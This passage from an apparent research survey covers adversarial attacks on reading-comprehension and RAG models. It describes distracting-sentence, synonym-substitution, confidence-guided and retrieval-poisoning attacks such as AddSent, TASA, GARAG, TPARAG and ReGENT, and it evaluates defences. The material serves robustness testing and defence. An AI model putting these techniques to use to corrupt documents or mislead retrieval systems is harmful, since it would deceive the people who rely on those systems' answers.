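To compare attacks fairly, a tester can limit each to the same number of changed words and report success at limits of one, two, three and more. Added sentences need a separate entry, because appending twelve words is not comparable to replacing twelve.

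### Transfer to other models

An attack may exploit a fault in one model or a weakness that many share. Testing the same rewritten passages on other models, without any further search, helps to tell these apart. Jia and Liang did this with single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM. The scores are F1:

| Passages | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble |
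|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| AddOneSent, no target | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| AddSent against single BiDAF | 32.7 | 34.8 | 34.3 | 37.4 |
| AddAny against single BiDAF | 58.4 | 60.5 | 4.8 | 46.4 |
| AddAny against the BiDAF ensemble | 48.8 | 51.1 | 25.0 | 2.7 |

AddAny's strings, built against single BiDAF, lowered that model's score by 70.7 points but lowered the scores of both versions of Match-LSTM by only 13 to 15 points, to near 60. Even the BiDAF ensemble still scored 46.4. AddSent's readable sentences lowered single BiDAF's score by 41.2 points and single Match-LSTM's by 38.7, so nearly all of their effect carried over to Match-LSTM.

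Most of that effect didn't depend on selecting sentences against a particular model, since a random AddOneSent sentence already lowered Match-LSTM's score by 32.4 points. Picking the worst sentence for BiDAF lowered it by another 6.3 points. Picking the worst one for Match-LSTM itself would have lowered it by another 11.7 instead of 6.3, so about half of the benefit of selection transferred. AddAny has no such baseline, which would be a score for random strings of question words, so it isn't clear how much of Match-LSTM's 13-point loss came from the search.

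Strings built against an ensemble transferred better to other models than strings built against a single model. The single Match-LSTM model scored 48.8 on strings built against the BiDAF ensemble, compared with 58.4 on those built against single BiDAF. Strings built against the Match-LSTM ensemble likewise transferred better to BiDAF than those built against single Match-LSTM. A string that fools several networks at once is perhaps less likely to depend on the quirks of one.

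In a transfer test, the tester should count flips only among questions that the new model answered correctly before the edit, because a wrong answer to a question it had already missed is not a transferred success. The tester should also say whether the set includes rewrites that failed against the original target. Confidence drops need care when compared across models, because a drop of 0.2 may be common for one model and rare for another.

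### What a report should state

Other researchers can reproduce a result and compare it with their own if the report gives:

1. the exact version of the target model, its settings and any prompt, with the date of the test if the model runs on someone else's servers
2. the dataset, how the tester sampled the questions, and how many the model first answered correctly
3. what the attack could see: answers only, probabilities, or the model's internal values
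4. the formula for confidence, including how it treats repeated answers and answers that move
5. the success criterion, with any threshold and the reason for choosing it
6. the number of questions without a rewrite, and how these and the failed attacks enter each average
7. which words the attack could change, whether it protected the gold answer, and how many words it changed or added
8. the maximum and typical number of queries, the success rate at several budgets, and the random seeds
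9. every automatic check, with its threshold and the number of rewrites that it rejected
10. scores before and after on the same questions, with right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes listed separately
11. results for random edits of the same size, both with a single attempt and with the same number of attempts as the attack
12. human validity figures for all rewrites and for the successes, with sample sizes and the corrected success rate
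13. for transfer tests, the model that the attack targeted and the new model's score on the original passages
14. the rewritten passages themselves, with the model's answer and confidence before and after each edit, so that others can apply a different criterion or denominator

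## Language models and retrieved passages

An extractive model can only select words from the passage, but a language model writes its answer freely, so it can word the same correct answer in many ways. It may also have learned the fact in training, in which case it may keep answering correctly after an edit because it doesn't need the passage.

A tester can find out what the model already knows by asking each question once without the passage. If the model answers correctly, a correct answer with the edited passage is weak evidence that it read the passage well.

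Free wording also makes exact match (EM) too strict, since it would mark "Precipitation falls because of gravity" wrong. In *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026) instead use inclusion match, which counts a response as correct if it contains any of the gold answers. They checked 468 responses by hand and found that 99.8% of the "correct" labels and 95.1% of the "wrong" labels were right.

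### Three ways to measure a language model's confidence

*Token probabilities* are the most precise measure, but many commercial services don't return them, and they depend on wording. Suppose a model gives "gravity" a probability of 0.60, "the force of gravity" 0.25 and "under gravity" 0.10, and an edit changes these to 0.35, 0.50 and 0.10. Confidence in the gold answer, "gravity", has dropped by 0.25, although the model is still just as likely to be right. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) note in *Confidence Elicitation* that the probability of the next token mainly reflects the choice of words, not certainty about the content. A tester can reduce the problem by adding up the probabilities of all the correct wordings, or by telling the model to answer in as few words as possible.

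*Repeated sampling* needs only the text of the answers. The tester asks the same question *n* times, with some randomness in the model's output, and takes the share of correct answers as the confidence *p*. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At *p* = 0.7, 20 samples give a standard error of 0.10. If two passages are sampled 20 times each, the difference in confidence between them has a standard error of about 0.14, so a true drop of 0.2 would be hard to tell from chance.

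A search makes the noise worse because it keeps whichever rewrite happened to score lowest. The tester should score the winning rewrite again on new samples before reporting its drop in confidence. Sampling also multiplies the number of queries. The earlier TASA search, with three keywords and four synonyms each, would go from 44 queries to 880 at 20 samples per query.

*Stated confidence* is the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, given as a number or a word such as "high". It is easy to obtain but coarse, and it may not match how often the model is right. Obadinma and Zhu found that an attack can lower it a lot without changing the answer.

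A 0.2 drop on one of these measures isn't equivalent to a 0.2 drop on another, so a report has to state which measure was used.

### A search guided by stated confidence

If a model returns only text, an attack usually learns just whether the answer changed. The Confidence Elicitation attack by Formento and colleagues gets a graded score by asking the model how sure it is:

1. Ask the model for several guesses at the answer (20 for two of the tasks tested, 6 for the other).
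2. Ask it to rate its confidence in each guess on a five-step scale from "lowest" to "highest".
3. Convert the ratings to points from 1 to 5, add up the points for each possible answer, and divide by the total.
4. Replace a word with a synonym, ask again, and keep the replacement if the score of the current answer has fallen.

Suppose a model makes six guesses at a yes-or-no question: "yes" four times, each rated "high" (4 points), and "no" twice, each rated "low" (2 points). Ignoring small constants in the published formula, "yes" scores 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.80. If swapping in a synonym lowers the four "yes" ratings to "medium" (3 points), the score falls to 12 / (12 + 4) = 0.75, and the search keeps the edit even though the answer is still "yes".

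The attack could change up to five randomly chosen words. The table compares it with the better of two rival attacks that use only the answer. Each figure is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

| Task | Llama-3-8B: answer only | Llama-3-8B: stated confidence | Mistral-7B: answer only | Mistral-7B: stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 9.7% | 19.7% | 16.1% | 17.9% |
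| AG-News | 26.7% | 30.7% | 26.4% | 38.3% |
| StrategyQA | 29.7% | 45.7% | 31.0% | 39.3% |

In SST-2, the model judges whether a film review is positive. In AG-News, it identifies the topic of a news item, and in StrategyQA, it answers yes-or-no questions that require some unstated reasoning. None of these tasks involves finding an answer in a passage, and Formento and colleagues leave free-form question answering to later work.

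Stated confidence may not explain the whole gain. The rival methods also search differently, starting from a heavily altered text and working back towards the original. The attack on Llama succeeded most often on StrategyQA, where the confidence scores were least informative. A standard measure of how well the scores discriminate, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.66 for StrategyQA and 0.97 for SST-2. Llama answered only about 60% of the StrategyQA questions correctly before the attack, not far above guessing, so many of its answers were probably easy to change.

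Some attacks also succeed because they use bad synonyms. In one example, "a refreshingly serious look at young women" became "a blithely serious heed at young women". The edit removed "refreshingly", the clearest word of praise, and Llama's rating of the film changed from positive to negative.

### The likelihood ratio in GARAG and TPARAG

GARAG, a 2024 attack by Cho and colleagues on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), uses a genetic algorithm to search for damaging low-level changes such as typos. TPARAG, the attack by Li, Zhang and Zhang that came up earlier, uses the same success criterion. An altered passage *c′* succeeds against the reader, the language model that answers from the passages, if

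P(a | q, c′) / P(a | q, c) < 1

This is the "any drop" criterion written as a ratio, so a fall from 0.900 to 0.899 counts. The size of the ratio can also mislead, because falls from 0.90 to 0.45 and from 0.02 to 0.01 both give 0.5, even though a model at 0.02 was already unlikely to give that answer. For a full success, the altered passage must also be more similar to the question than the original was, so that a retriever is likely to pick it.

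GARAG does well by this standard. In the published results that Li, Zhang and Zhang reprint, 85.5% of its altered passages for Natural Questions lowered the correct answer's likelihood, and 73.3% met both conditions. But lowering the likelihood does not always reduce accuracy. In one of Li, Zhang and Zhang's comparisons, 89.8% of the passages from PoisonedRAG, an older attack, met the likelihood criterion, yet GPT-4o's EM on Natural Questions was 83, one point higher than without an attack.

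TPARAG's results with Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker's model show the same mismatch. GPT-4o was again the reader, with 100 questions from each dataset.

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM, original passages | 82 | 97 | 92 |
| EM, no passages | 67 | 94 | 70 |
| EM, altered passages | 65 | 56 | 28 |
| Altered passages that lowered the likelihood | 100% | 77.2% | 85.8% |

Every altered passage for Natural Questions met the success criterion, but EM fell only to 65, two questions below the score with no passages. On TriviaQA, fewer passages met the criterion, but EM fell by 41 points. Li, Zhang and Zhang suggest that this happened because the criterion ignores how far the likelihood falls, and because the likelihood comes from the attacker's model, which may react differently from GPT-4o.

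Being able to answer a question without a passage gives a model only limited protection against altered passages. GPT-4o answered 94 of the TriviaQA questions correctly without passages but only 56 with the altered ones, so the altered passages led it to miss at least 38 questions that it had answered correctly unaided.

Much of GPT-4o's drop is justified, because TPARAG's edits replace key facts and don't preserve the answer. Whether the new answer is an error depends on the system's task. A system meant to report what its documents contain should follow the altered passage, but one meant to give true answers should detect that the passage conflicts with what it learned in training. A tester has to choose between these tasks before scoring and should state the choice in the prompt.

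Li, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, masked every mention of the gold answer in texts that a language model had written from retrieved passages. As a control, they masked a random stretch with the same number of words. Masking the answer lowered F1 by 37 to 65 points across three reader models. The control lowered F1 by at most 13 points and in some runs raised it slightly. An attack that is allowed to delete or replace the answer can therefore cause a large drop without exposing any weakness in the model.

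The choice of mask also affected F1. On one dataset, replacing the answer in the texts with a standard mask symbol gave an F1 of 21.6, while replacing it with the word "thing" gave 9.7. Word rankings based on masking could be similarly sensitive to the mask used.

### Edits from Wikipedia's revision history

Wikipedia's revisions are a better test of how models cope with ordinary rewording. Wu and colleagues took passages from six datasets and used neighbouring revisions of each paragraph as the original and edited versions. They tested forty-two models in total.

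The BERT-style models' performance barely fell on average. On SQuAD 1.1, their F1 fell by 0.2% to 1.0% of its original value. To see what the harmful edits had in common, Wu and colleagues compared 384 SQuAD 2.0 cases in which at least one of these models went from right to wrong with 384 in which all of them stayed right.

The harmful and harmless edits differed most clearly in location, with the harmful ones changing the answer sentence much more often. Edit size had almost no correlation with failure, and the mix of edit types was similar in both groups. Copy-editing still accounted for more than 40% of the harmful cases, apparently because it changes the answer sentence more often than other edits do.

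Annotators also gave wrong answers in 29 (14%) of the harmful cases they checked, but this may reflect hard questions more than bad edits. In 26 of the 29, the passage doesn't answer the question, and Wu and colleagues suspect that people would have got these wrong with the original text too. Showing annotators the original passages would have shown whether this is true.

Some ordinary edits to a passage mislead models the way distracting sentences do. One question asks which Goldman Sachs CEO is an alumnus of the University of Chicago, and the original passage names Jon Corzine. The edited version has a longer list of alumni, including Jon Winkelreid, a former chief *operating* officer of Goldman Sachs who is CEO of a different firm. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B both changed their answers to Winkelreid.

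To test language models, Wu and colleagues assembled two harder sets of questions, with 234 from SQuAD 1.1 and 442 from SQuAD 2.0. They measured inclusion match before and after the passages were edited.

| Model | SQuAD 1.1 set | SQuAD 2.0 set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 93.2 → 85.9 | 80.1 → 75.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.0 → 83.3 | 51.6 → 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.3 → 81.6 | 80.5 → 74.2 |
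| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.6 → 73.9 | 61.3 → 55.4 |

GPT-4o's drop on the SQuAD 1.1 set amounts to a net loss of 17 answers out of 234.

The way Wu and colleagues chose the questions inflates all these drops. They kept a question only if at least one BERT-style model got it right from the original passage and wrong from the edited one. They also counted the failures in both directions for each pair of passages and used the direction with more failures, so the "edited" passage may be the older version.

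Suppose editing the passages for 1,000 questions changes an old model's answers from right to wrong on 30 questions and from wrong to right on another 30, leaving its overall accuracy unchanged. If a tester keeps only the 30 questions that went wrong, the old model's score on them falls from 100% to 0%. A newer model that shares some of the old model's weaknesses will also do worse on those 30 after the edits, even if its accuracy on all 1,000 hasn't changed.

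DeBERTa-large, one of the strongest of the older models, lost 0.5% of its F1 on the unselected SQuAD 1.1 passages but 15.2% on the harder set. GPT-4o wasn't used to select the harder set, so selection probably inflated its 7.3-point drop less. The drop shows that innocent revisions can mislead GPT-4o, but not how often this happens on a typical page.

Smaller language models were also tested on unselected revisions from four other datasets. Their inclusion match fell by 3% to 5% on BoolQ and by at most 2.4% on HotpotQA. On DROP, which requires arithmetic and counting, and on TyDi QA, the changes ranged from a 10% loss to a 3% gain. These tests did not include GPT-4o.

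Wu and colleagues caution that the language models' training data may have included the benchmarks. A model that has memorized an answer could look robust to an edit that would have misled it on unfamiliar material.

### Random synonyms, paraphrases and split words

The same study applied sixteen artificial edits to SQuAD passages. Unlike TASA, it didn't search for the synonyms that would most harm a particular model, so its edits are closer to the random baseline recommended earlier. The table covers five of the edits.

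| Edit | BERT-base, change on SQuAD 1.1 | GPT-3.5, change on SQuAD 1.1 | People still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms from PPDB | −9.3% | −4.1% | 62% |
| Words suggested by RoBERTa | −3.3% | −1.7% | 48% |
| Paraphrase of the whole passage | −6.2% | −3.6% | 48% |
| Words split in two | −26.0% | +0.2% | 74% |
| Distracting sentence at the start | −24.1% | −9.2% | 28% |

Splitting words did more damage to BERT than any other edit but had no effect on GPT-3.5. Part of this gap could come from scoring, since BERT's figures use F1 and GPT-3.5's use inclusion match. The gap is still a reason not to predict a language model's weaknesses from BERT's. Synonyms affected GPT-3.5, but less than they affected BERT. Of the five edits, adding a distracting sentence did the most damage to GPT-3.5.

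The last column comes from a separate check on SQuAD 2.0. For each kind of edit, Wu and colleagues took 50 questions that the edit had made GPT-3.5 get wrong and asked people to answer them from the edited passage. On the other eleven kinds of edit, people scored between 46% (rewriting in another style) and 70% (inserted characters).

These figures suggest that invalid edits caused a large share of the apparent failures, but they probably understate how many edits were valid. People saw no unedited passages for comparison, and SQuAD 2.0 includes the kind of unanswerable question behind most of the invalid Wikipedia cases. The 28% for distracting sentences also conflicts sharply with Jia and Liang's results, in which people reading passages with such a sentence still reached an F1 of 89.2. Selecting only GPT-3.5's failures would explain some of that difference, because a sentence that really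 does answer the question will mislead both people and models. The estimates are also rough because there were only 50 cases per type of edit, and the 95% interval for synonyms runs from about 48% to 75%.

On SQuAD 2.0, where a model may reply that the passage has no answer, random synonyms had opposite effects on different models.

| Model | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | Overall |
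|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −23.7% | +13.0% | −6.6% |
| BERT-base | −23.3% | +4.9% | −9.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | −5.6% | −15.6% | −7.6% |

The synonyms made the two small models more likely to predict "no answer", so they got fewer answerable questions right and more unanswerable ones. GPT-3.5's score fell more on the unanswerable questions, which suggests it had become more likely to answer when it shouldn't. The overall scores don't show this difference, since GPT-3.5's are close to those of DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters. A tester should report the two kinds of question separately, and a test based on confidence should record how much probability moves to "no answer".

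### Whether an edit reaches the reader

In the Wikipedia tests, the question-answering model receives the edited passage directly. In a working RAG system, a retriever first has to select the passage from a large collection. Many systems then use a reranker, a slower but more precise model that reorders the results before the top few go to the question-answering model.

In ReGENT, the word-substitution attack by Song and colleagues, the system had to retrieve the edited document before it could affect the answer. The attacker could see only the system's response and whether the document was among the three retrieved. On 100 factual questions with Llama-3-8B as the reader, the document was in the top three for 65, and the attack produced a wrong answer for 45. With GPT-4o, the figures were 64 and 40. The attack changed only 4% to 5% of the words, about five in a document of average length,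 and people rated the naturalness of its successful documents at 4.5 out of 5.

Most of ReGENT's success came from getting the document retrieved. When Song and colleagues rewarded the attack only for making the document more relevant to the question, and not for influencing the reader, it still succeeded on 40 questions, compared with 45 with the full reward.

Song and colleagues designed ReGENT to make a model answer incorrectly, rather than to lower its confidence in the correct answer, and the published checks don't establish that the edits preserved that answer. They report a similarity of more than 99% between the original and edited documents, but Chiang and Lee found that such scores barely change even when words are replaced with their antonyms. The system that Song and colleagues attacked also had no reranker.

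*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied product recommendation instead of question answering, using a retriever followed by Qwen3-8B as both reranker and reader. It tested seven attacks that edit a product's description to get the product recommended. When the product had originally ranked tenth, about a fifth of the edited descriptions fell out of the retriever's top ten. The share was about a quarter for edits built token by token using gradients, and 5% to 12% for text written by a language model. When the product had originally ranked sixth, 88.5% of the edited descriptions stayed in the top ten.

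For products in tenth place, the average success rate across the seven attacks was 30% when the researchers guaranteed the edited description a place among the retrieved results, and 23% when the retriever had to find it. The reranker ran in both cases. Gradient-based edits succeeded at most 2% of the time when the retriever had to find them, but they had hardly worked even with a guaranteed place. Fluent rewriting survived retrieval best and is also the hardest kind of edit to filter out by perplexity.

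If an edited passage drops out of the search results, an attacker who wants to promote a product fails. An attacker who wants to weaken a correct answer might still succeed, because the reader model loses the evidence unless another document contains the same fact. The model's lower confidence would then be justified, and the fault would lie with the retriever. A tester should therefore record whether the system retrieved the edited passage, and report the reader model's errors only when it did.

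*Confundo* (2026) points out that real systems split documents into chunks before indexing them, while many attack studies use documents too short to split. In a long article, a distracting sentence could end up in a different chunk from the answer sentence it is supposed to compete with.

A model with a search tool may answer a question without opening any of the pages it finds. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gave the same search results to seven configurations of such models. Depending on the model, they relied on the short extracts in the results and opened no pages between 2.6% and 76.0% of the time. An edit outside those extracts could not have affected these answers.

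### Models of 2026

No one appears to have published a test that searches for answer-preserving passage edits against the leading language models of 2026. GPT-4o was the strongest reader in the TPARAG, ReGENT and Wikipedia experiments, and its scores shouldn't be taken as estimates for models two years newer.

Some related results suggest that newer or larger models are harder to disturb. When Li, Hua and colleagues masked a random stretch of text, Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 to 13 points of F1, while the newer GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5-35B ranged from losing about 1 point to gaining about 4. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), frontier models resisted four rounds of pushback combined with a fabricated source in 90% to 100% of trials, while an 8-billion-parameter model did so in at most 27%.

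Neither experiment reworded the evidence or searched for the edit that would most reduce a given model's performance. In prompt tests by Romanou and colleagues, harmless changes still lowered the accuracy of recent models. In Hu and colleagues' attacks on Jev, a full search caused far more wrong decisions than a single edit, so a newer model that withstands random changes may still fail against an attacker who can try hundreds of rewrites.

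## Training models on rewritten passages

In adversarial training, developers rewrite passages from the training set, keep each question's gold answer, and train the model on a mixture of originals and rewrites. They want the model to resist edits it has never seen, but it may only learn to recognise the edits in its training data.

### What the training rewards

An extractive model's usual training loss is the negative logarithm of its confidence in the gold answer. If a share *r* of the training passages are rewrites, the average loss is

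loss = (1 − r) × mean of −ln P(a | q, c) + r × mean of −ln P(a | q, c′)

In the earlier numerical example, a distracting sentence lowered confidence from 0.84 to 0.35, which raised the loss on that passage from 0.17 to 1.05. Training reduces the loss by raising the gold answer's score or lowering the rival answer's. Ideally, the model does this by learning which words are synonyms and checking whether each sentence is about the subject of the question.

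However, the loss depends only on the answer, so a model can also reduce it by using clues in the rewrites that reveal the answer. TASA, for instance, puts its synonyms only in the answer sentence. A model could learn that an odd phrase such as "Alive immunity" marks the sentence containing the answer. Testing the model on passages with odd synonyms in other sentences would show whether it had learned this shortcut.

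Training on invalid rewrites is also a problem because it rewards the model for being confident in answers the passage doesn't support. Human evaluators judged that about a fifth of TASA's rewrites no longer supported the gold answer.

Developers of image models can generate new adversarial examples at every training step, but Jia and Liang point out that this is infeasible when the attack is slow. Li and colleagues measured 15.82 seconds per example for TASA, so one pass over SQuAD's 87,599 training questions would take about 16 days. The experiments below instead use a fixed set of rewrites made before training, so the edits do not adapt as the model changes.

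### A model that learned to ignore the last sentence

Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on the original SQuAD examples plus a copy of each with an AddSent-style distracting sentence. They skipped the crowdworkers' corrections, which would have cost too much for the whole training set. A control model saw only the originals. The scores are F1:

| Training passages | Tested on originals | Tested on AddSent | Tested on AddSentMod |
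|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 75.8 | 34.8 | 34.3 |
| Originals and copies with a distracting sentence | 75.1 | 70.4 | 39.2 |

The training raised the model's score by 35.6 points on AddSent but by only 4.9 points on AddSentMod. AddSentMod adds the same kind of sentence, but at the start of the passage and with different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject AddSent's usual fake answers. If it had learned to compare each sentence with the question, most of the gain should have carried over to AddSentMod.

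AddSentMod changes the position and the fake answers together, so the result doesn't show which shortcut mattered more. Changing one at a time would.

*Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) introduces AddSentDiverse, a method meant to remove both shortcuts from the training data by putting the distracting sentence in a random position and varying the fake answers. However, a randomly placed sentence can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. One SQuAD passage introduces Peyton Manning and continues "He is also the oldest quarterback ever to play in a Super Bowl". If a sentence about Jeff Dean comes in between, "He" seems to mean Dean.

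### From TASA to AddSent

Cao and colleagues replaced varying shares of SQuAD's training examples with TASA's versions and fine-tuned BERT on each mixture. With a suitable share, BERT became more robust to TASA and lost little accuracy on the original passages. It also did better on AddSent, which it had not seen in training.

This transfer is encouraging, but BERT could still have learned the position shortcut of distrusting the last sentence, because TASA and AddSent both put the distracting sentence at the end of the passage. A test on AddSentMod would have helped to settle this. BERT had no short list of fake answers to memorise, because TASA picks them at random from the whole dataset. AddSent contains no synonym edits, so the improvement there isn't evidence that BERT got better at handling rewording.

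### Retraining on Wikipedia revisions

Wu and colleagues retrained six BERT-style models after adding ordinary edits to the original training data. They took these edits, 5,262 revised passages with 22,033 questions, from the revision histories of the articles in SQuAD's training set. The table gives F1 on the harder SQuAD 1.1 set described earlier, before and after retraining.

| Model | Original passages | Edited passages | Relative drop |
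|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 70.5 → 63.4 | 47.6 → 51.9 | 32.4% → 18.2% |
| BERT-large | 83.7 → 80.1 | 70.2 → 67.5 | 16.1% → 15.8% |
| SpanBERT-large | 88.2 → 86.6 | 74.8 → 76.1 | 15.2% → 12.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.2 → 87.2 | 79.5 → 76.5 | 11.9% → 12.2% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 89.6 → 90.9 | 78.8 → 81.1 | 12.1% → 10.8% |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.5 → 91.8 | 78.5 → 81.5 | 15.2% → 11.2% |

After training, the relative drop in score from original to edited passages shrank for five of the six models. However, the drop can shrink just because the score on the originals falls, and that score fell for five of the six models on each set. BERT-large counts as slightly more robust by this measure, yet it did worse on the edited passages than before. Only four models improved on the edited passages, compared with all six on the SQuAD 2.0 set.

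Part of the improvement may come from how the researchers built these sets. They selected questions on which the edits had misled at least one BERT-style model, and the selection used the six original models but not their retrained versions. Even a model retrained on the original data with a new random seed would make some of its mistakes on different questions, so it might do a little worse on the original passages and a little better on the edited ones. The study did not include such a model as a control.

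Wu and colleagues also retrained the models on thirteen kinds of artificial edit, including typos, synonyms and deleted words. This helped with the Wikipedia revisions too, sometimes more than training on revisions did. Perhaps this is because many revisions leave the answer sentence unchanged, whereas random edits throughout a passage are likely to change it. DistilBERT, the weakest model, generally benefited most, and larger models gained less.

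### Edited examples in the prompt

For language models, Wu and colleagues tried a cheaper approach. They put two worked examples in the prompt, each with both its original and its revised passage, and tested twelve models. These are inclusion-match scores for three of them on the harder SQuAD 1.1 set:

| Model | No examples: original → edited | With examples: original → edited |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 84.2 → 73.1 | 83.3 → 77.8 |
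| OLMo-7B | 90.2 → 82.9 | 76.5 → 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.6 → 68.4 | 61.1 → 47.4 |

The relative drop shrank for five of the twelve models, but only Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answered more questions correctly from the edited passages. OLMo-7B's drop shrank from 8.05% to 0.56% because its score on the original passages had fallen sharply. Qwen2.5-3B got worse on both versions, and its drop grew from 13.04% to 22.37%. Artificially edited examples gave similarly mixed results.

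Some of the lost accuracy may come from the scoring, because inclusion match favours long responses and the examples may have made the models more concise. A prompt with unedited examples would have shown whether the edits themselves had any effect.

### Contrastive training guided by named entities

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh mixed AddSent examples into the training data of two ELECTRA models. For the 14-million-parameter model, a 20% share of AddSent examples raised exact match on AddSent from 53.99 to 66.57 but lowered it on SQuAD from 78.16 to 62.85. At 30%, both scores were below their starting points. The 110-million-parameter model improved on both at a 20% share, from 68.90 to 88.43 on AddSent and from 85.46 to 89.97 on SQuAD.

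They then added a loss for cases where the model picks the wrong name, place or date. Software finds up to five other entities in the passage of the same type as the gold answer, and the model has to score the gold answer above them:

contrastive loss = −ln [ exp(S_gold) / (exp(S_gold) + Σ exp(S_rival)) ]

S is the sum of a span's start and end scores. The total loss weights the contrastive loss and the ordinary loss equally. If the gold answer scores 3 and a single rival scores 3.5, the contrastive loss is 0.97, and it falls to 0.13 when the gold answer leads by 2. This directly trains the model to widen the gold answer's margin over the highest-scoring wrong answers.

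The larger model's scores rose to 89.89 on AddSent and 90.73 on SQuAD. Adding AddSent examples to the training data produced 19.5 of the 21 points gained on AddSent, and the new loss added the other 1.5. The 1.5-point gain may not be repeatable, because each setting had few training runs.

The test data may also overlap with the training data. AddSent's questions come from SQuAD's development set, which has 10,570 examples. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh say they trained on exactly that many SQuAD examples, and they don't explain how they kept training and test questions apart. Overlap could explain why the larger model improved on clean passages, but not why the small model got worse.

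This defence was tested only on AddSent, not against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could choose questions whose answers are ordinary phrases, which the extra loss doesn't cover.

### Unanswerable questions and second answers

Models trained in the usual way on SQuAD 2.0 may return "no answer" when an added sentence seems to contradict the question. Tran and Kretchmar address this with a new loss function and modified training passages.

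For an unanswerable question with *n* input tokens, the new loss sets the target probability to 1/n for every token, instead of treating "no answer" as a span at a special token. A second term evaluates each token separately as a possible start or end of an answer, and the model abstains if its best span scores below zero.

The modified passages give about 20% of the answerable questions a second answer that is plausible but false. Ten models answer each question from ten unrelated passages, and their most common answer that differs from the gold one becomes the second answer. GPT-3.5 writes a sentence containing this answer, which is then inserted at a random position in the passage. In one such sentence, "Resolution 46/3" established genocide as a crime. During training, both answers count as correct.

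These are average F1 scores for BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT on answerable questions:

| Training | Original | AddOneSent | Negated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 83.3 | 55.4 | 29.7 |
| New loss only | 80.7 | 52.5 | 26.3 |
| New loss and second answers | 78.4 | 68.5 | 62.0 |

The full method reduced the average drop in score under the two attacks from 40.7 points to 13.2, but the new loss function alone left it at 41.3. The second answers therefore provided the protection, presumably because the models stopped treating a conflicting sentence as a sign that the question had no answer. The full method lowered scores by 4.9 points on the original answerable questions and raised them by 5.0 on the unanswerable ones.

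The training may have lowered the models' confidence in correct answers, which F1 doesn't measure. When a passage has two correct answers, the ordinary part of the loss is lowest if the model gives each a start probability of 0.5. A model trained this way might also split its probability when a distracting sentence resembles a second answer, even if it still returns the right one. Tran and Kretchmar did not test the defence against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could try to lower confidence by writing the most convincing second answer possible.

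### Reranking answers by shared names

Majumder, Samant and Durrett (2021), in *Model Agnostic Answer Reranking System for Adversarial Question Answering*, leave the model unchanged and rerank its ten best answers. For each answer, the system counts how many words from the question's named entities also occur in named entities in the sentence containing the answer. It selects the answer with the highest count and breaks ties by the model's original order.

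Reranking raised F1 on AddSent from 40.9 to 61.2 for BERT and from 21.4 to 45.4 for BiDAF. It works because AddSent usually changes a name. In 100 failures that Jia and Liang examined, 75 of the distracting sentences had a different name from the question. On original passages, BiDAF's F1 hardly changed, but BERT's fell from 89.4 to 80.2. Reranking would therefore raise BERT's average F1 only if more than about 31% of passages had been attacked with AddSent. For AddOneSent, where the gain was only 3.8 points, the threshold is about 71%.

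Majumder and colleagues also tested reranking on BiDAF against the trigger strings of Wallace and colleagues. It added between 1.7 and 5.3 points for "who", "when" and "where" questions and lowered the score slightly for "why" questions. They did not test an attack designed with knowledge of the defence, which would be easy to devise. For the question about ABC's domestic television distribution, the attacker could write "The ABC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution", which keeps the name but doesn't answer the question.

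Their main conclusion is that a high score on AddSent is weak evidence that a trained defence has taught the model to read more carefully. Reranking, which relies on counting names, beat a more elaborate defence for BERT by about 19 points on AddSent and another for BiDAF by about 23.

### How to test a defence

Researchers should test a defence on kinds of edits that its training data did not include. If a model was trained on passages with sentences added at the end, the tests should also include sentences added elsewhere, synonym substitutions, paraphrases and ordinary revisions. Changing one feature at a time helps identify any shortcut the model has learned.

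The attacker should then search for new rewrites, using the retrained model's outputs and knowledge of the defence. Rewrites chosen to fool the old model exploit its weaknesses, so almost any retrained model will look better on them. Researchers can measure how much of the improvement comes from this effect by retraining a second model for equally long on original passages only. The search also needs a large budget, because training may only make the model take longer to fool, as it did in the experiment by Tamber and colleagues.

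An evaluation should report absolute accuracy on both original and edited passages, not only the relative drop between them. It should also include edits that remove the answer from the passage, because a model that has learned to give the original correct answer after every edit may still give it when the passage no longer supports it.

Retraining can shrink the confidence drop between original and rewritten passages without making the model more confident on the rewrites. For example, if retraining lowers a model's confidence in the correct answer from 0.90 to 0.60 on an original passage and leaves it at 0.50 on the rewrite, the drop shrinks from 0.40 to 0.10.
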